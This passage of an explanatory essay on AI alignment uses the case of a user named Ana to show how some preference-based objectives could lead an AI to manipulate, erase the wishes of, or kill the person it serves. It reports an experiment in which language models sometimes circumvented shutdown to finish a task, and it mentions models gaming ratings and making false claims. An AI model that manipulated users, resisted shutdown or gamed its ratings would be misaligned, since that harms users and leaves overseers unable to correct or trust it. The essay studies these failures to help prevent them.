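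An AI that looks only at someone's initial preferences can even have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. He would hate it once he became a poet. His initial preferences imply that the AI should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then score every further step at −10. If Ana came to hate her book halfway through, an AI working from her original list would keep pushing her to finish it.

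The model can represent a killing, but the result depends on numbers that the designers have to supply. Under initial reward, Ana's starting preferences include her wish to live, so her death lowers the score. Under real-time reward, Ana can't judge the steps after her death, so the designers have to decide how to score them. If they give each of those steps 0, and the steps while she is alive score slightly below 0, as on the debit model, killing her scores better. Final reward has the same gap, because she isn't alive at the end to judge.

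Designers could also limit how far ahead the AI plans. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which the AI can cause one irreversible change in a person's preferences. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal plan under real-time reward causes the change. A short horizon removes this reason for slow influence, but a system that looks only one step ahead also ignores delayed harms, such as the trust a user loses after clicking on clickbait. A short horizon also wouldn't protect Ana from a helper who can erase her wishes in a single step.

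### Asking every person Ana could become

The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal for allowing some influence. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total according to cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every cognitive state the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which any alternative that is better according to one $\theta$ is worse according to another. This allows a tutor or a therapy chatbot to change its user if the user would approve both before and after.

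Killing Ana fails this test if she could be in even one state in which she would rather live. Altering her is less clear. Suppose the book will never get written unless the AI helps, and suppose Ana could come to lose interest in it. These are invented scores for the two versions of her:

| What the AI does | Ana, who wants the book | Ana, if she had lost interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
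| Helps her finish it | 5 | −1 |
| Erases the wish | 0 | 1 |

The Ana who had lost interest would regret two years of writing, so she vetoes the help. If the AI erases the wish instead, she is glad to have her evenings free, and the Ana who wants the book scores this no lower than doing nothing, since the book doesn't get written either way. Erasing the wish therefore passes the test and beats doing nothing. Designers can prevent this by having the present Ana score the change to her preferences itself at, say, −1. Then erasing her wish also fails the test, and the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can represent a dislike of being influenced only indirectly, and suggest letting people's reward functions include scores for changes in their own preferences.

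The test can also stop an AI from saving Ana's life. If she falls ill, and she would want to die in some possible state of mind, that version of her could veto the medicine. The set $\Theta$ includes states that only the AI could bring about, so the more thoroughly an AI could change people, the more vetoes it has to respect.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The result is more worrying because they assume that the designers already know everyone's reward functions and how they change, so better data about people wouldn't remove the choice between unwanted influence and excessive caution. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They add that if no action passes their test, it may be worth asking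 whether anyone should build the system.

### Limiting how far an AI may change someone

*Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a workshop in January 2026, takes up this model. It objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and it treats influence as something to limit instead of something to eliminate. The AI tries to maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints that the paper calls meta-preferences:

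- The AI shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- By the preferences she has at the end, the person should endorse how things went.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences shouldn't be expected to grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

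The constraint on endorsement does little to protect Ana's wishes by itself. If the AI erases her wish for the book and she ends up content, she will endorse what happened. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the limit on influence. The paper measures influence at time $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

which is the distance between the preferences to expect under the AI's policy $\pi$ and those to expect under the baseline policy $\pi_0$. One limit applies to $\Delta_t$ at each step and another to its sum over time.

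This formula compares averages, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the strength of Ana's wish to finish the book would stay at 5 under the baseline. If an AI tossed a coin to decide whether to erase the wish or double it to 10, the expected strength would still be 5. If the designers measure preferences by strength, the formula would give an influence of zero, even though the AI would be certain to change her wish. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome, and then averaging the distances, would close the loophole.

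The choice of baseline also matters. The paper suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some settings and a human tutor for education. It concedes that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because helping that person would count as excessive influence.

The constraint on factual errors separates some good persuasion from bad. If the AI truthfully tells Ana that a better book on her subject has just come out, her errors shrink, whereas they grow if it invents the book. But the limit on influence applies equally to true and false claims. True news that changes her mind overnight may exceed it, while a slow campaign of flattery may stay within it. People can still learn from an AI under this limit, but only at the rate the limit allows.

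The paper's idea of well-being covers both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, so killing someone who would have done well lowers the score, but killing someone whose future looks bad might raise it. The constraints don't clearly prevent this. A dead person has no preferences to compare with the baseline, and if the program drops her from the comparison, killing her uses none of the allowed influence. Death closes off all her options, but the paper gives no formula for the constraint on closing off options, and that constraint matters most when the AI is unsure what she wants. A designer who adopted this framework would be wise to forbid killing separately.

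### Leaving the scoring rule uncertain

A different approach is to make the AI less sure of its objective, but it has to be unsure about the right thing. Doubt about what people want makes the shortcut more attractive. Suppose an AI with a debit objective and the current count doesn't know which of two books Ana wants to write. Serving her is now riskier because the AI might help with the wrong book, while killing her still scores 0 whichever book she had in mind.

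Making the AI uncertain about how to score people's wishes works better. Proofs in population ethics show that no ranking of populations can meet certain sets of conditions that each seem compelling, so designers have some reason not to commit an AI to a single ranking. Suppose they weight the credit score at 30% and the debit score at 70%, both with the current count. An attempt to serve Ana again has a 90% chance of success.

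| What the AI does | Debit score | Credit score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to serve her | −0.8 | 14.4 | 3.76 |
| Kills her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erases the first two wishes | 0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Leaves both unmet and gives her twenty easy wishes | −8 | 20 | 0.4 |

Combining the two scores ranks serving Ana first, which neither score does alone, because each penalises the other's shortcut. This works for any credit weight between about 11% and 56%, assuming that a point on one score is worth a point on the other, which would need to be defended. The range shrinks as the number of easy wishes the AI can give Ana grows. If it can give her 72 or more, no weight ranks serving her strictly first.

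The AI could keep the two scores separate instead of weighting them, and treat an option as better only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Killing Ana is then worse than erasing her wishes, which has the same debit score and a higher credit score. But serving her, erasing her wishes and giving her wishes that are easy to satisfy can't be ranked, so the AI may do any of them. If it had no way to erase wishes, killing her would be permissible too. Incomplete preferences like these remove the AI's reason to insist on a shortcut but don't give it a reason to avoid one. The designers still need a rule for what the AI does when the two scores rank options differently, and an obvious one is to ask Ana.

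### Deferring and shutting down

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies when a machine would ask a human to decide. It uses an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but only the human knows what that utility is. The robot learns about it from her choices, and can then act, do nothing, or defer to her.

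If the human is perfectly rational, deferring to her never does worse than acting alone, so the robot stays under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants, because a robot that relies on a single best estimate treats her decision only as a chance for error. Even then, a very error-prone human may be worth overruling. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, and the version with a single best estimate never deferred.

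Preferences can be incomplete because some options are hard to compare. If Ana must choose between two options she can't rank, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will mistake this for error, and if it is certain about her preferences, it will then avoid her supervision. Letting her answer that she can't rank them solves this problem. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers who collect human preferences to train language models usually force a choice.

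In this game the score can rule out killing Ana, because the robot is maximising her utility over outcomes and she ranks her own death low. This objective differs from minimising the number of unmet wishes, and deferring to her wouldn't fix a system whose real objective was to minimise that number. The basic game also assumes that her utility is fixed and that the robot only has to learn it. If the robot can change what she wants before it asks her, she may approve of the change, and asking gives no protection.

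The paper treats shutdown instructions separately, citing an experiment in which language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes circumvented a shutdown to finish a task. If a system loses 1,000 points for ignoring an instruction, it will still ignore it to complete a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. They call such utilities non-Archimedean because, unlike with ordinary numbers, enough small gains don't always add up to more than a given loss.

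This protects Ana only if somebody gives the instruction in time. A full solution also requires that the system not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. That requirement should rule out both killing the person who would press it and making her stop wanting to.

A commenter on Dai's post suggested giving a rule against killing the same priority, by scoring outcomes with two numbers, killing first and people's preferences second. Someone replied that tiny differences in the probability of killing would then decide almost everything, although people accept some risk of death when they drive to a shop. Under this rule, Ana's helper couldn't buy her sister a plane ticket, because the flight might crash. The commenter answered that risking a life isn't the same as killing. Most people think about it that way, but someone else asked how the two would differ for an AI that could foresee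 nearly everything.

A threshold would be more practical. The designers could forbid any action with more than, say, a one in a million chance of killing someone, and have the AI choose among the remaining actions by their ordinary score. But a million independent actions just below that threshold would together have about a 63% chance of killing at least one person, so the limit would have to cover the total risk as well.

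It also matters whether the rule is about killing or about deaths. An AI penalized for every death, whatever the cause, would have a reason to prevent births, since everyone who is born eventually dies. A rule against killing by the AI itself avoids this, but like McMahan's constraint, it must be combined with a score that also increases when Ana is kept alive.

### Following the norms of a role

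Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences, an AI should follow standards suited to its job, much as people expect different things from a doctor and an accountant. A general-purpose assistant should aim to do what a good assistant would do. It would avoid claiming certainty about what Ana wants, and when her options are hard to compare, it would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It would let her values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people, and might refuse if she asked it to harm them.

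An AI that really followed these norms wouldn't be trying to reduce a count of wishes, so it would gain nothing by removing one. The norm forbids killing regardless of how much a satisfied preference is worth. People who disagree about whether the debit model is true can therefore still agree that an assistant mustn't kill or drug its users. The norms also leave room for ordinary persuasion. The assistant could tell Ana that her third chapter doesn't work, even though she might then give up the book.

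Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. People who rate a language model's answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they benefit them personally. But training on these ratings turns the norm back into a score, and a model may learn to get good ratings without following the norm, as the chatbot that made false claims about bookings did.

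A similar problem arises when an assistant's objective is the sum of its scores on each task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this gives the assistant a reason to steer people towards requests that are easier to satisfy. If Ana asks for help with her book, the assistant might score more by getting her to ask for a birthday card instead. That comes close to removing her wish, even though nobody told the assistant to minimise anything.

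They suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences. It would have a complete ranking of outcomes for any fixed sequence of requests, but outcomes that follow different sequences would be incomparable. It would then try to do well at whatever Ana asked, with no preference about what she asked for. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale. The assistant would also have no reason to avoid changing her requests by accident, so it would still need the norm against manipulation.

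Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom a system affects to negotiate the norms or, where that isn't practical, for designers to work out what those people would agree to. They expect people to agree on a set of norms much more easily than on how to rank all outcomes. That seems right for a norm against killing, but it is less clear for a norm against manipulation, which has to distinguish legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, because people draw that line in different places.

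Carroll and colleagues give an everyday case in which it is hard to say whether an AI should follow a person's earlier or later preference. Alice has health problems, and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. One good human assistant might remind her of what she said and then place the order, and another might refuse. If the AI had spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, many people would say that it shouldn't simply accept her new request.
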